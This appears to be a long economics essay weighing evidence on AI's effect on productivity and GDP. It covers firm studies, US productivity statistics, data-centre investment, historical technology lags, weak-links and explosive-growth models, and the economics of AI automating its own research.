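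That trial is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. METR reported in February 2026 that developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with newer tools, though the range of uncertainty still included no gain. The follow-up probably understated the benefit, because some developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The developers in the first trial misjudged their own speed, which is still a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

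### What changed inside firms

Speeding up one task, such as writing code, raises a firm's output only if the rest of the work can keep up. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms to compare early adopters of AI coding tools with later ones. Developers produced more code, but the firms' output of software rose by less. Code review was the obstacle with AI agents, which carry out longer pieces of work on their own. Reviewers took longer, left more comments and sent more of the code back.

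Suppose a project takes 50 hours of writing code and 50 hours of review. If AI halves the writing time, the project takes 75 hours and the team can finish a third more projects. If the reviews also take 20% longer, the project takes 85 hours and the gain falls to 18%, even though the programmer still writes code twice as fast.

This wasn't a randomised trial, so firms that adopted early may have differed in other ways. The obstacle could also shrink quickly, because AI can review code too. But the same mechanism held back early electric factories.

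Manufacturers have used AI for longer, mostly to inspect parts, predict breakdowns and control machines. In a 2025 paper, Kristina McElheran and colleagues used Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021 to study its effect on American factories. Productivity and profits fell at first after factories adopted AI. Factories that had adopted it before 2017 later grew faster than others, provided they survived. The losses were concentrated in older businesses, and about a third of their losses came from giving up established ways of managing production.

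The pattern matches the productivity J-curve, but the size of the early loss is very uncertain. A simple comparison gives a loss of 1.3 percentage points. Correcting for firms' choice of whether to adopt AI raises the estimate to around 60 points, which is hard to believe as an average for working factories. Looking only at survivors also overstates the later gains. The data predate ChatGPT, so they cover a kind of AI that firms had to fit into physical production lines.

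Chatbots have had almost no measurable effect on workers' pay or hours. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, such as journalism, accounting and software development, and matched the answers to official employment records. By 2024 most of the employers encouraged their workers to use chatbots. Users said they saved about 3% of their time on average. Earnings and recorded hours hadn't changed in any of the occupations, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1%.

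Productivity could have risen even though pay didn't change. Workers who finish early may take on other tasks or improve their work, which adds to output, or they may take a longer break, which doesn't. Employers could also keep the gain instead of raising pay. But a time saving of 3% is small compared with the results of the trials, and most of the workers who reported it had employers who were trying to make chatbots work.

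In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. American executives did report gains in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), especially in finance and highly skilled services, but the measured gains were smaller than the ones they perceived. Most of the gains seemed to come from new products and higher demand, with less from cutting costs.

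The two surveys can both be right if a few firms gain a lot. If one firm in ten becomes 10% more productive and the rest see no change, the average gain is 1%. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, described a similar pattern in July, according to 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*. He thinks perhaps a tenth of firms have worked out how to get large gains from AI, while most have barely started and some are less productive for now because they have hired people to explore what AI can do. The one-tenth figure is a guess, but it fits the survey answers.

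Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis examined 490,000 earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, and found that executives increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity (Lichtenberg 2026, *Fed study*). Executives have a good reason to tell investors that their spending on AI is paying off, so the calls are weak evidence that it is.

### From a task to the whole economy

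The arithmetic that limits the gains from cheap electricity also applies here. If AI speeds up some tasks, the time saved across the economy is roughly:

*share of workers who use AI × share of their hours spent on tasks where they use it × time saved on those tasks*

If 40% of workers use AI for a tenth of their hours and it saves them a quarter of that time, the economy saves 1% of its working hours. National statistics can barely detect a gain that small, even though a 25% time saving looks dramatic in a trial. Bottlenecks could reduce the gain further.

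Bick, Blandin and Deming got a similar result from their November 2024 survey. Users said AI had saved them 5.4% of their hours in the previous week, equivalent to 1.4% of all workers' hours. They calculated that this could raise labour productivity by 1.1%. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2025), Deming argued that AI had already raised American productivity. The 1.1% estimate assumes that people judge their time savings correctly and turn the saved time into output. METR's developers misjudged theirs, and nobody has measured well how much of the saved time becomes output.

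Gains in one industry also may not carry over to another. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, point out that most trials cover office and software jobs and provide little evidence about construction. They divided American industries into three groups by how exposed their work is to AI. The most exposed group, which includes finance and information, had faster productivity growth, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady. If AI were driving the difference, the gap should have widened.

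All of these limits can loosen. More people can use AI, each person can use it for more of their work, and the time saved per task rises as models improve. In the example above, tripling the share of hours and doubling the time saved would raise the gain from 1% to 6%.

### What data-centre construction has added

Building AI has had a clearer effect on GDP than using it, though the effect is smaller than the total spending. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Firms would have spent some of that without the AI boom, so Furman counts only the spending above its 2015–2022 trend, which reached 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026.

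Most of that money goes abroad. Furman assumes that the United States imports about 90% of the computers, 80% of the communications equipment and 10% of the construction, or 75% overall. Subtracting these imports leaves domestic production worth about 0.3% of GDP. Counting all the investment without subtracting imports would make the boom look four times as large.

Furman then ran the spending through the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy, which allows for knock-on effects such as higher interest rates. In the model, the spending raised GDP by about 0.3%, close to the result of the simple subtraction, and lowered unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. Adding the stock-market boom doubled the effect on GDP to 0.6%, because people with more valuable shares spend more. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in American share values since ChatGPT's release.

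The 0.6% is a gain in the level of GDP, not an annual growth rate. The extra spending began in mid-2024, so it has added a little under 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. Both booms could also end, which in the same model would lower growth by about half a percentage point in the following year and a quarter of a point in the year after.

Furman calls this one model's result, not the definitive answer. The most important assumption is the import share, which trade data suggest could be higher, making the effect smaller. The stock-market half is even less certain because it requires judging which stock gains to credit to AI. Using a broader measure that includes software, Soto and colleagues found a meaningful contribution to growth from 2025 to early 2026, but it varied greatly from quarter to quarter as imports rose and fell.

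The building boom has also put pressure on the rest of the economy. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that demand from data centres had raised the price of memory chips and some other goods enough to add to inflation.

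If current plans go ahead, the AI investment boom will become much larger. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that the plans would require investment of about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than in the American railway or electrification booms.

### The rise in American productivity

American labour productivity has been growing faster than it did in the 2010s. The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' revised figures for businesses outside farming, published in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) on 8 December.

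| Period | Growth in output per hour (% a year) |
|---|---|
| Since early 1947 | 2.2 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, at an annual rate | 4.9 |

The last figure is the highest since 2020, but it covers only three months. Output per hour rose by about 1.2% in the quarter, and the annual rate is what that pace would produce over a year. The first estimate was 3.6%. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, attributes the revision to an increase in the estimate of GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. Productivity growth in the previous quarter was only 2.1%.

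Some economists see AI's effect in these numbers. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas first concluded that the gains from trials had not reached national statistics, but decided in March 2026 that a large upward revision showed signs of them. The information sector, which includes software publishing and is among the heaviest users of AI, offers some support. Its output per worker grew by 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2% for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026).

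The sector employs only 1.8% of workers but produces roughly 5.5% of GDP. Its productivity grew about six percentage points faster than its average since 2010, enough to add about 0.3 points to national growth, which would be a large contribution from one sector. However, the sector includes data centres, which have a lot of equipment and very few staff. Opening one raises the sector's output per worker even if nobody works differently, so the figure combines the effects of building AI with those of using it.

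The main argument against crediting AI with much of the pickup in productivity is timing. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. Growth has averaged 2.3% since the end of 2019, and ChatGPT didn't exist for the first three of those years.

Output per hour in American business grew by 2.5% a year between early 2023 and mid-2026, up from 1.5% between 2005 and 2022, according to International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026). It was still below the 3.3% of the computer boom from 1996 to 2004. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco attribute 1.3 points of the 2.5 to more capital and heavier use of existing workers and equipment. These factors contributed about 0.6 points more than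 they did between 2005 and 2022. That leaves about 0.4 points of the one-point acceleration for everything else, including AI, remote work and the many businesses started after the pandemic.

AI also accounts for part of the 0.6 points. Data centres are capital, and the growth accounts for steam and computers included the capital that embodied a technology in that technology's contribution. AI spending could also have raised demand, keeping existing workers and machines busier. That would raise measured productivity even if nobody used AI, but the gain would disappear when demand fell. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, leaves open whether AI's effect is a lasting benefit or a temporary boost.

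Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is more sceptical. He told 冯 in July that total factor productivity (TFP) did not drive productivity growth in 2024 and 2025, and that it was falling in 2026. That was before the strong third quarter, and TFP is sensitive to how economists measure capital. In the same article, Furman suggested that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, which would be about one thirtieth of the rise of around 14% over that period.

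Furman's half a point and the worker survey's 1.1% are the best available estimates of the benefit from using AI. Spread over the three and a half years since early 2023, they imply that using AI has added 0.15 to 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Both estimates are rough, and the true figure could be close to zero. Even a contribution at the top of that range would be hard to confirm, because the latest revision alone raised measured productivity growth over the past year from 2.1% to 2.4%.

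Daly (2026) compared AI with electrification and the internet using ten-year averages of productivity growth, and said AI didn't look "quite there" yet (*Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR's Policy Forum*, Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, November). A ten-year average is slow to show the effects of a technology that most people have used for less than four years.

### What the statistics miss

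National accounts measure services badly, and people use AI most in services. Statisticians often infer a service firm's output from its revenue, so they need to know how prices have changed. Suppose a law firm takes 10 hours to draft a contract and charges $1,000 for it. AI cuts the time to six hours, and competition cuts the price to $600. Lawyers now draft two thirds more contracts per hour, but the firm still earns $100 per hour. If statisticians miss the fall in price, they will record no productivity gain.

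Soto and colleagues describe two further problems. When one industry buys AI services from another, the benefit may not appear in the part of the accounts where AI did the work. That makes industries harder to compare, though it needn't change the national total. As with computers, statisticians also miss much of the spending on reorganisation, including most of what Furman's struggling firms spend on exploring AI.

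GDP leaves out almost all free use of AI at home. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money they would accept to give up generative AI for a month, and estimated from the answers that it was worth $97 billion to consumers in 2024, beyond what they paid for it. That is about 0.3% of GDP, similar to Furman's estimate for data-centre construction, though people might not really accept the amounts they name. The internet also had large benefits that GDP missed. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) cites research that found large gains to households from good internet access. These omissions are a limit of the measure rather than a mistake in the statistics, because GDP isn't meant to include benefits that people get for free.

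These omissions could easily hide a few tenths of a percentage point of growth, but not explosive growth. Li reports that US GDP grew by 2.1% in the year to mid-2026. If the true rate were 5%, statisticians would have missed nearly $1 trillion of output that year.

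## Whether the historical lag applies to AI

Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, so AI may take longer than people expect. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, makes this point in a set of slides on AI. Written out in full, the argument from history has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to raise national output noticeably.
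3. The causes of those delays apply to AI as well.
4. Rapid GDP growth from AI within a decade is therefore unlikely.

Charles Jones adds that AI's effect could be large even if it takes 30 years to arrive in full. The conclusion depends on the size of the effect, which none of the premises address.

### AI as a general-purpose technology

Baily and colleagues find that generative AI probably has all three features of a general-purpose technology: it is spreading widely, it has led to further inventions, and it keeps getting cheaper to build and run. The inventions include agents that handle medical paperwork and software that helps robots map their surroundings. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024, and a dollar spent on a graphics chip that year bought nearly 60 times as much computing power as in 2007.

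They also think generative AI may be an "invention in the method of invention", a tool like the microscope that makes research itself more productive. Most inventions raise growth only while they are spreading, but more productive research can raise it for much longer. Their evidence is indirect. American AI patents rose by about half around 2018 and have stayed at that level, but those patents measure research on AI, not research done with it, and the rise came before ChatGPT. More relevant records of conversations with Anthropic's AI, Claude, show that programmers and scientists use it more, relative to their numbers, than people in other occupations do, though heavy use doesn't prove that they discover more.

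AI is therefore very likely a general-purpose technology, but the laser is one too, and it had no visible effect on national growth. Baily and colleagues warn that generative AI may have to match the gains from earlier kinds of AI just to keep productivity growing at its recent pace. Charles Jones describes a similar possibility as the most pessimistic view, in which AI is the latest in a series of great ideas that have each kept American growth at 2% for a while longer.

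Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, accept the argument from history for almost every technology. They expect fusion, for example, to be valuable if it becomes cost-effective, but not to cause explosive growth. They make an exception for AI that can do most or all human work. Firms can invest in more machines, power stations and computers, but not in more people, so labour limits how fast the economy can grow. AI that replaced workers would remove that limit, which neither steam nor electricity did.

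On this view, AI could meet every criterion for a general-purpose technology and still be a poor match for earlier ones. The exception doesn't cover AI that only helps people with some of their tasks, which is how most firms use it now.

### When AI's clock started

According to Edquist and Henrekson, electricity and computing both took 40 to 50 years from invention to a substantial rise in productivity growth. The table applies that lag to three possible starting dates for AI.

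| Starting date | Years elapsed by the end of 2026 | Expected rise in productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1956, a workshop at Dartmouth College gives the field its name | 70 | 1996–2006 |
| 2012, the neural network AlexNet wins an image-recognition contest | 14 | 2052–2062 |
| 2022, OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 4 | 2062–2072 |

Counting the historical lag from 1956 puts AI's effect on GDP in almost exactly the years of the American computer boom, which AI did not cause. Early AI programs mostly followed handwritten rules, while today's systems learn from data, so 1956 is a poor starting date for the same reason that selenium cells are a poor start for solar power. The present technology was invented closer to 2012. ChatGPT's release in 2022 was more like the opening of Edison's power station, which came about 40 years before the surge in factory productivity of the 1920s. An equal delay after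 ChatGPT's release would end in the early 2060s.

AI could also count as a late improvement to computing, as high-pressure steam was to the steam engine. High-pressure steam had a lag of 20 to 40 years. Counting from 2012, the same lag would place AI's effect between 2032 and 2052. A lag of historical length could therefore end in six years or in more than forty.

The claim that the lag lasts decades is based on only a few technologies, and the evidence is stronger for some effects than for others. Electricity was already adding a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth well before the 1920s. The historical record is a reason to doubt that growth will accelerate sharply soon after a technology's invention, but it is consistent with a smaller early contribution.

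### Which causes of delay still apply

High prices and old equipment slowed electricity and steam, but they should matter much less for AI. A firm can use AI over its existing internet connection without scrapping anything. In Hornbeck and colleagues' simulations of American mills, old equipment caused little delay when the new technology was cheap to install. A shortage of skills may also matter less, since AI can explain how to use itself and supply some of the missing expertise.

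Reorganisation is harder to speed up. Baily and colleagues report that to get much from earlier kinds of AI, firms needed teams from several departments with access to data from the whole company. The economist Timothy Bresnahan found that adoption was concentrated where little reorganisation was needed, such as in firms that had been digital from the start.

AI may be able to do part of the reorganising. It can rewrite old software, convert records and draft new procedures, work that firms often put off for years. But managers still have to decide which departments to close and persuade the staff to cooperate. In French cotton spinning, much of the improvement came from badly designed mills closing, and AI can't do much to speed up the failure of a firm that still has loyal customers.

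Regulation could delay AI in medicine, law and government, where the rules often require a qualified person to do or approve the work. Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, expects doctors, lawyers and unionised public employees to resist being replaced. Tom Davidson, who wrote the report under review, replies that AI might do most of the work while a qualified person signs it off, and that places with looser rules would prosper and be copied by others.

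Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out, and by the 1840s the government had given up. AI would offer governments even larger economic and military gains, so a worldwide ban would be hard to maintain.

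But the British government took about sixty years to repeal its restrictions. A delay of about ten years would be enough to support the argument from history, and European rules on burning gas in power stations lasted longer than that. Erdil and Besiroglu's case is therefore stronger for the century as a whole than for the next decade.

Physical work also limits how much AI can raise productivity. Benjamin Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which would save the driver's labour but would not get passengers to their destinations any faster. To make travel many times more productive, someone would have to invent a faster vehicle and then build the infrastructure for it. Research has physical limits too. An AI scientist that needed a larger particle collider to test a theory would have to wait for people to build one.

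Trust is another obstacle. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's economic effects will take decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from product development and from adoption, which can go only as fast as people and institutions change. Where mistakes are dangerous, they expect adoption to be slow because users have to test each system in real conditions. One of their examples is a program that hospitals use to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was widely used, but when researchers checked it, they found that it missed about two thirds of cases.

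Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits hospitals and courts much better than software or customer support, where mistakes are usually easy to correct. Workers have also adopted generative AI at least as fast as they adopted the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably reply that much of this use is light, and the evidence from firms so far supports this.

Electricity for data centres is a physical limit on AI. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. That would be growth of roughly 16% a year. Slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment are holding back construction.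 Developers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland have planned far more data centres than the local grids can now support.

More efficient chips can make up for some of the shortage. Baily and colleagues report that one recent generation of Nvidia chips produced about four times as much AI output as the previous one for similar power. If electricity use doubled and chips became four times as efficient, data centres could do eight times as much work. That would probably be enough for office workers to use AI much more, but perhaps not enough to replace most of them. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force of 165 million.

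The causes of delay apply to AI more in some parts of the economy than in others. Firms that write software or answer customers' questions online could get most of the benefit within a few years, but hospitals, builders and governments, which account for a large part of GDP, could take decades.

### How delay and size combine

A technology's effect on growth depends on how much it finally raises output and how long it takes to spread. Suppose adoption follows an S-shaped logistic curve, and the logarithm of output rises in proportion to adoption. The largest boost to annual growth is then:

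*peak boost ≈ 1.1 × S / T*

*S* is the natural logarithm of the final output ratio, so a 15% gain gives ln 1.15, or 0.14. *T* is the number of years adoption takes to go from 10% to 90%. On a logistic curve with growth rate *k*, *T* is 2 ln 9 / *k*, and adoption rises fastest at the midpoint, by *k*/4 a year. The peak adoption rate is therefore (ln 9) / (2*T*), or about 1.1/*T*.

A technology that eventually raised output by 15% and took 30 years to spread would add at most about 0.5 percentage points to annual growth. To add 10 points with a *T* of ten years, a technology would have to multiply output by about 2.5. The table shows the peak boost for other combinations of output gain and *T*, in percentage points a year with continuous compounding.

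| Final level of output compared with no AI | 10 years to spread | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 times | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 times | 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 2.5 times | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 times | 25 | 13 | 6 |
| 100 times | 51 | 25 | 13 |

World output now grows by about 3% a year, and an extra 25 points would bring ordinary annual growth to about 33%, just above the usual threshold for explosive growth. To add that much, AI would have to raise output about tenfold if it spread over ten years, or about a hundredfold over twenty.

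The formula doesn't include the years before adoption reaches 10%, so a long wait before that point delays the boom without shrinking it. Only a slow spread after that point makes the boom smaller. The historical delays include both the wait and the spread, so a single figure such as 40 years can't show how large the boom will be.

Delay alone therefore doesn't show that AI won't cause rapid growth. Growth won't be explosive if AI raises output by only 15%, however fast firms adopt it, but a hundredfold increase would produce growth with no precedent in a large economy, even if spread over forty years. The starting date still matters for growth in the next decade, because a boom that begins in 2040 would leave growth before then almost unchanged.

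Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) forecasts a small final gain, with American GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075 than it would be without AI. It projects that AI will add an average of about 0.15 percentage points a year to growth over the first decade, and that growth will return almost to its old trend once adoption is complete.

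### Adding up tasks

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates AI's effect with a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the productivity gain is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. In Fortune (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI could meaningfully affect only about 4.6% of tasks within a decade and that it made them about 14% more productive. These estimates imply a TFP gain of about 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

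In June 2026, Acemoglu still expected a gain of only about 0.55% over the next decade (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). But in an interview that MIT News quotes, he said AI had accelerated in late 2025 and early 2026, and that agents had become much better at coding and other simple cognitive tasks.

The method is sound for modest cost savings, but the answer depends almost entirely on its two inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated a boost of 0.7 points a year, about ten times his. If AI cut costs by half on 40% of tasks, the same multiplication would give a 20% gain. If that gain arrived over ten years, it would add about two points to growth at its peak.

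Acemoglu's estimate now looks too low. If either Furman's rough figure of half a point or the 1.1% from Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey is right, AI has already added about as much as Acemoglu expects it to add over the next ten years. His calculation also leaves out new kinds of work and faster scientific discovery, the two ways AI might do much more than cut costs.

### Weak links

Even if AI did a large share of work for free, the rest of the work would limit output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the remaining tasks "weak links". For example, if an architect could design a house in a second, builders would still need months to build it.

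Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti calculate what would happen if some tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed:

*new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))*

Here *s* is the share of GDP that currently goes to the automated tasks, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At an elasticity of 1/2, making 30% of the economy free raises output by a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. Their preferred elasticity of 0.3 gives only 1.17. The table shows how much the result depends on the elasticity.

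| Share of GDP made free | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 1/2 | Elasticity 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, about the size of software | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 30% | 1.17 times | 1.43 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 1.35 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 400 times |

If half of all tasks became infinitely productive, Benjamin Jones expected income to rise by only 50%, while Davidson expected output to quadruple. Davidson used an elasticity of 2/3, and the 50% figure implies an elasticity of about 0.37 in the formula above. Over ten years, a 50% gain would add at most 4.5 percentage points to annual growth, while quadrupling would add about 15.

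Nobody knows the right elasticity of substitution for tasks that AI has yet to automate. Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates of how easily firms substitute machines for workers, which range from 0.45 to 0.87. Charles Jones and Tonetti point out that firms can also move a task from workers to machines, which makes machines and workers easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. The correct elasticity is therefore probably lower than those estimates suggest.

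The formula itself understates the gain, because it assumes that the replaced workers stay idle. If they and their equipment were equally useful in the remaining tasks, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1 − *s*). With 30% of the economy automated and an elasticity of 0.3, the gain would be 66% instead of 17%. A programmer needs time to retrain as an electrician, so the gain in the first few years would be closer to 17%.

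Charles Jones and Tonetti's full model lets workers move between tasks. They base it on American data and estimate that since 1950, machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. If tasks had stopped moving from people to machines in 1950, at least 87% of the TFP growth in American business since then would not have happened.

The researchers estimated how quickly firms had automated tasks by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic measurement". If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The historical estimates are therefore much less certain than the argument about weak links.

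They simulated two futures with the model and describe the numbers as preliminary. If automation continues as it has in American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. If machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the work. Infinite income is impossible, so this result shows only that the model predicts extremely rapid growth before it stops making sense.

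The second simulation already starts too fast, with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the current American rate. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Charles Jones, argues that even this scenario is too slow. It predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come earlier than the model allows. It cites growth of 13% for 2040 in the fastest scenario, compared with 9.6% in the March version of the paper.

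In the simulations' slower scenario, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether people eventually do none of the work or always do 3% of it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones concludes that growth will speed up only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. If he is right, modest growth over the next decade will be poor evidence about what happens once automation is nearly complete.

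### If AI could replace workers

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) draws on a much longer history than that of steam and electricity. World output grew faster and faster for most of the last 10,000 years. By one estimate, growth first passed 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

Many growth theorists explain the past acceleration of economic growth with a feedback loop. New ideas raised output, which could support more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when families in richer countries began having fewer children. Output per person in the leading economies then grew at around 2% a year. If AI could do the work of people, extra output could pay for more AI instead of more children, and growth could start accelerating again.

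Erdil and Besiroglu express this in two equations. In the first, output equals *A* × *K*^*β*, where *A* is the level of technology and *K* is everything people can build, including AI workers. In the second, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(−*φ*) × *I*^*λ*, where *I* is spending on research. A larger *φ* means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly as technology advances. Growth keeps accelerating if:

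*λ/φ + β > 1*

An estimate of how quickly ideas have become harder to find in the United States puts *λ/φ* at about 0.32, so *β* must be above 0.68. This means that doubling the number of machines and AI workers must raise output by more than about 60%. The condition holds easily if doubling every input doubles output, as economists usually assume. It might not hold if land, energy or minerals became scarce.

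Charles Jones and Tonetti base their own assumption about research on the same study, so the two sides largely agree on how hard new ideas are to find but disagree about whether, and how soon, AI will take over almost all tasks.

Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could be explosive without any new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough. With an investment rate of 20%, the economy in their model grows by 30% a year if an AI equivalent to one worker costs less than about $15,000. They estimate the cost at $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and a middle estimate of the human brain's computing power. A higher estimate of the brain's computing power would raise the cost tenfold, though the price of a given amount of computing power was halving about every two and a half years. The calculation leaves out robots, which AI would need for physical work.

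Benjamin Jones considers sustained growth of 30% a year very unlikely. At that rate people would be about 700 times richer after 25 years. Firms would have to replace most of their equipment repeatedly, and workers and owners would fight to protect what they had. He also points out that when an industry becomes very productive, its prices fall and it makes up less of the economy. In 2018 an American farmer set a record by harvesting 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine, but agriculture is now only a few percent of GDP.

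Davidson replies that AI could greatly raise incomes before anyone needed new infrastructure. If everyone could consume as much as people who now spend $1 million a year, world output per person would rise about a hundredfold. Benjamin Jones objects that poor countries already fail to use existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and that AI wouldn't obviously solve those problems. Davidson's example is also optimistic about physical goods, since people who spend $1 million a year also buy houses, land and other people's time.

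Benjamin Jones and Davidson ended their exchange closer together than their conclusions suggest. Jones accepted that 30% growth was more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade, than indefinitely, and Davidson agreed that it becomes less plausible the longer it has to last.

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections, including regulation, scarce resources and slow automation, and judged each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. The objections are stronger in combination, and Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even if AI becomes able to do nearly all human work. They also warn that their models extend far beyond any conditions economists have observed.

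Slow automation is the objection that resembles the historical lag. Erdil and Besiroglu think the period between AI's first noticeable effect on the economy and full automation could last 30 to 40 years at most. They expect the largest gains to come at the end, because automating the last few tasks removes the last weak links. Charles Jones and Tonetti also expect this, but they think full automation will come much later.

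### AI that speeds up its own development

Historical lags could be a poor guide to AI if it shortens its own lag by improving itself. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Staff supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

OpenAI published similar figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, its agents completed without help about 46% of their research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

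These numbers are rising very fast, but they measure AI's share of the work, not how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26% of research for free and the elasticity of substitution between research tasks were 1/2, research output would rise by about 35%. If AI did 90%, output would rise tenfold. The weak-links formula therefore implies that most of the acceleration would come late in research too.

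Whether the acceleration would continue depends on the returns to research effort. If these are above 1, better AI adds enough research effort to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research and nothing else limited progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The productivity gains so far are too small to start this process, but newer systems are probably approaching the necessary level, according to the paper.

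Shortages of human researchers, training data or computing power could also get in the way, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Laboratories need computing power for experiments as well as for running AI researchers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that a million researchers can't usefully divide every problem among themselves. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI thinks an explosion would still be likely without that assumption, but could come later.

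Better AI also has to change the production of goods and services before GDP can rise much. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would greatly raise growth even if people still did all the research. Automating research alone might not have that effect.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a faster result from a simulation that links software research to the rest of the economy. In the simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and the extra output pays for more research. Simulated growth becomes infinite within six years.

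As in Charles Jones and Tonetti's model, infinite growth marks the point where the simulation stops being realistic. With weak links, the result holds only if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The best evidence of such speed comes from AI companies, whose staff work mostly on computers and whose managers have strong reasons to automate. Hospitals or building firms would be a better test, but researchers have far less data on how quickly AI is taking over tasks there.

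## Forecasts of growth from AI and the record of earlier forecasts

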